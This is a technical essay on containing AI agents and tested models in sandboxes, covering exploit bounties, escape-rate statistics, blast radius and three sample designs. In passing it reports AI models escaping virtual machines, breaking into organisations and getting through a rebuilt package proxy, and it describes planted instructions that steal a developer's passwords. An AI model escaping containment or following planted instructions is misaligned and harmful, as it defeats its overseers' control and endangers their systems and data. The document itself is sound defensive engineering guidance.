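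The argument for treating a bounty as a floor on the attacker's cost is that anyone with an unreported escape from KVM can sell it to Google for $250,000, so a criminal who wants to buy it should have to offer more. Cybernews quotes an engineer who thought PwnEscape would fetch $1 million in the underground market. He gave no evidence, but his guess is above the bounty, as expected.

This is a minimum price for buying an exploit, though, and a poor guide to the cost of finding one. According to Clubic, PwnEscape took its finders three days and less than $700 in AI model fees, plus their own labour, and Vercel paid them $50,000. Once somebody has claimed a reward, its value is closer to a maximum than a minimum for the cost of finding the exploit, since few researchers would knowingly spend more than they could win. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SC Media that the $250,000 reward for Januscape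 had motivated one researcher, whereas AI tools would soon search every neglected part of Linux at once, at about a tenth of the earlier cost. His company works in AI security, so he may be exaggerating the saving, though PwnEscape appeared within months.

The price floor also doesn't cover every escape. Google pays only for flaws in KVM, so PwnEscape, which was in the host's networking code, would apparently have earned nothing from kvmCTF. Attackers who want a cheaper exploit would presumably look in code like that. Published exploits are free, and a buyer can use an unpublished one on every host that runs the same software, so a $250,000 exploit that works on 1,000 hosts costs $250 per host.

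Bounties are still useful for identifying boundaries that are too weak. If a host holds data worth $10 million to a criminal, a boundary that costs $250,000 to cross is plainly not enough on its own. A high bounty doesn't prove that a boundary is strong enough, especially against an AI agent, which finds exploits itself instead of buying them.

### Counting past flaws

An operator could instead count how often researchers have found an escape that would have worked on its hosts. For a carefully configured Firecracker host on an Intel or AMD processor, the 2026 count is one, PwnEscape. At 95% confidence, one event in a year is consistent with a true rate from about one in 40 years to more than five a year.

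A longer record would narrow the range but might also mislead, because it includes only the flaws people have found. Someone who estimated the rate for PwnEscape's code in 2025 would have counted zero flaws in 17 years, even though hosts were vulnerable the whole time.

Vulnerability lists are also a poor source for estimating how often a single layer fails. gVisor's developers normally assign a CVE only if a flaw crosses the sandbox's boundary, is specific to gVisor, and doesn't require the attacker to control the configuration. A flaw that lets an attacker take over the Sentry but go no further doesn't qualify by default. The list therefore mostly omits cases where one layer failed and the other held, which an operator would need to estimate *p* and *b* separately. An operator can collect these cases privately by recording every attack or test that got through one layer and stopped at the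 next.

### What a run of trials without an escape can prove

If an operator runs *n* independent trials and sees no escape, the 95% upper confidence bound on the escape probability per trial is about 3/*n* for large *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *q*)^*n*, the chance of seeing no escape when each trial has escape probability *q*, equal to 5% and solving for *q*. After 1,000 runs with no escape, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3% per run.

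That is a weak guarantee for a busy service. At 10,000 jobs a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30 escapes a day. The worked threat model allows the coding service one escape in ten years. Showing with 95% confidence that the service meets this standard would take about 110 million trials without an escape, or 30 years of its normal work.

The bound also applies only to the attackers and conditions in the trials. A thousand runs in which an agent fixes bugs provide almost no evidence about an expert trying to escape. They also don't cover models released later, or conditions after someone publishes a new exploit. The rule also assumes that the operator would have noticed an escape, which is doubtful given that two of the organisations Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed.

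Hiring or building a hostile attacker makes each trial more informative, but such trials are usually very few. Edera had Claude Opus 4.6 spend days trying to break out of one of its sandboxes, and the model failed. This single failure rules out only a success rate above 95%. Running the same model a thousand times would provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials, because the runs would tend to try the same ideas and miss the same flaws. It is more useful to read what the attacker tried and how far each attempt got.

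None of these methods estimates *p* reliably to within a factor of ten. An operator can still use the formula to compare designs, since an error in *p* often affects both sides of the comparison. The blast radius is easier to establish, because the operator can log in to a host and see what is there.

### Making an escape less valuable

The company in the first example could reduce its $35,000 expected loss in several ways. The last row assumes that a host holds 20 customers' data and that the damage is proportional to the number of customers.

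| Change | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $35,000 |
| Add a third layer with the same shared causes | $25,000 |
| Halve the shared fraction *b* | $24,000 |
| Miss a quarter of escaped attackers instead of half | $18,000 |
| Put one customer on each host | $1,800 |

If each host serves only one customer, a customer who escapes a sandbox gains little, because everything on the host is already theirs. To reach anyone else, they need a second step, such as a stolen credential or an attack over the network. Dedicated hosts also prevent leaks between customers through a shared processor, but they have unused capacity much of the time.

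As a compromise, Google groups jobs by how much protection they need. *Workload Security Rings* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2023) describes a simple version with two pools of machines. Sensitive jobs run only on trusted machines, and jobs with weak protection run only on untrusted ones. Jobs that are sandboxed or built from reviewed code can run in either pool, using whatever capacity is spare. These jobs aren't allowed to start new jobs on other machines, so an attacker who hijacks one in the untrusted pool can't use it to move into the trusted pool.

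If one pool becomes overloaded, Google's engineers may temporarily lift the scheme's rules to prevent an outage, which Czapiński and Wolafka acknowledge increases the risk. A service that runs strangers' code should be more reluctant to lift them, since a stranger may be able to cause the overload. Such a service can make jobs wait instead.

**The host should hold no useful credentials.** Cloud machines can usually get credentials for other cloud services from a local metadata service. AWS's *Security considerations for running containers on Amazon ECS* advises customers to block containers from reaching that service and to give the machine as few permissions as possible. Blocking access only protects against code that is still in its container, because an attacker who controls the host can request the credentials as the host. After an escape, only the limit on permissions helps. The host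 also shouldn't store passwords for the database, other hosts or the job scheduler.

The scheduler needs particular care. Allclair and Kaczorowski describe an attack in which a compromised machine tricks the scheduler into sending it sensitive jobs. Czapiński and Wolafka warn that an attacker can use a Kubernetes machine's own permissions to move through its cluster. Putting the sandbox hosts in a separate cluster keeps both attacks from reaching the rest of the company, but it adds administrative work.

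Wiping a host after each customer, or at least every day, removes an attacker who was waiting for someone else's data to arrive, but it doesn't help with data copied before the wipe. Deleting a rented virtual machine is enough, but on a physical server an attacker might have altered the firmware, the software that starts the machine before the operating system loads. When Google moves a machine between pools, it removes all the jobs, reboots the machine, and runs a cleaning process that also checks the firmware.

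Sandbox hosts should have their own network, with no route to the company's offices, databases or build systems. Equipment outside the host has to enforce this separation and any limits on outgoing connections, because an attacker who takes over the host's kernel can change the host's own firewall. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, a container escape could let an attacker crash the host, steal customer data, or reach other cloud services and cluster metadata. An operator can check a design by asking what would still prevent each of these effects if an attacker had root on the host.

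### Three cases side by side

The right number of layers depends on who is attacking and what they would gain. The table applies the method to a developer running a coding agent on a laptop, the coding service from the worked threat model, and a laboratory testing a model with strong cyber skills. The deadlines are judgements, and an operator with better information should change them.

| | Developer's laptop | Service for many customers | Test of a model with strong cyber skills |
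|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A virtual machine that shares only the project folder | A microVM for each job, with its jailer, on a host that serves one customer at a time | A microVM on a dedicated physical host, inside a network with no route out |
| Patch deadline | A week, or two days once an exploit is public | Two days for any flaw a guest can reach, or stop the affected jobs | Before the next run starts, with current runs stopped |
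| Monitoring | A log of outgoing connections, and approval for new destinations | Automatic alarms on VMMs and decoy passwords, with staff on call at all hours | Someone watching live who may stop the test alone, with logs on another machine |
| Blast radius | The project and one short-lived token | One customer's current jobs | An empty host that the laboratory will wipe |
| Redesign if | The agent needs production passwords or more of the disk | Any job reaches the host, or two customers turn out to share one | The model gets past any layer, a crash goes unexplained, or a much stronger model arrives |

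The laptop's likely attacker is someone who has planted instructions in a web page or a software package to steal the many passwords stored on the computer. Moving valuable things out of reach would protect the developer more than a third layer would. The virtual machine should have no access to the home folder or the Docker socket, and the agent should get a token that works for one repository and expires within hours. The developer also has to run the project's build scripts inside the virtual machine.

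A plain container would be reasonable on a spare computer with nothing on it. On a main computer, the virtual machine is worth the trouble because the developer can't wipe the host after every job and nobody is watching it at night. The threat model changes once the agent needs passwords for live systems, and it then makes more sense to run the agent on a remote machine built for that purpose.

The coding service faces attackers who are paying customers and can prepare for as long as they like. Dedicated hosts let it meet the condition that no single flaw in a kernel or VMM may expose another customer's data. An attacker who exploited a flaw like PwnEscape would control a host that held only their own jobs. The company wipes the host, including its firmware if it is a physical server, before another customer uses it.

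A cheaper design for a company that rents its machines is to give each customer an ordinary cloud virtual machine and run the jobs in gVisor inside it. gVisor's default method of intercepting calls doesn't need nested virtualization. To reach another customer, an attacker would have to escape gVisor and then the cloud provider's virtual machine. These layers have different developers, and on many clouds they run on different kernels, so *b* should be fairly low. However, the company would depend on the provider to patch the outer layer, and jobs that open many files would run more slowly.

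The service can't always meet a two-day deadline by patching, because its Linux distribution may take weeks to ship a fix. The service therefore has two days to patch the flaw, block it or stop accepting jobs, and the company should decide beforehand who can order the service to stop.

On the laptop, monitoring mostly limits what leaks out, while for the service it has to catch an attacker between the escape and the second step. Dedicated hosts lengthen that interval, which gives the same staff a better chance of catching the attacker.

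The laboratory should assume that the model will defeat the first layer. The laboratory asks the model to write exploits in its tests, and at least one model has already found new flaws and used them to escape from a QEMU virtual machine in about half a day. If the first layer's *p* is set to 100%, containment depends entirely on whatever surrounds the host. That outer layer should share as little as possible with the inner one. A network with no physical or configured route to the internet is a good choice, because taking over a kernel doesn't create a route.

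Some connection has to remain because the model usually runs outside the sandbox. If the testing program also stays outside, as AISI's does, the laboratory has only one narrow channel to examine. The laboratory can install software packages in advance, build imitation targets on the isolated network, and check before each test that connections to the outside fail.

A known flaw is enough reason for the laboratory to delay a test, because no customers are waiting and the model being tested may know every published exploit. The laboratory also has to treat crashes more seriously than the other two do, because automatic restarts would give the model repeated attempts, which helped the agent in the Trail of Bits test.

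When a model gets past a layer, fixing the flaw it used is not enough. OpenAI rebuilt its package proxy after the first compromise in July 2026, and agents got through the new one within 48 hours using a different flaw. The trigger in the table requires a redesign because the failed layer has proved weaker than the laboratory assumed. Before running the model again, the laboratory should remove the exposed component or put a different kind of boundary around it.
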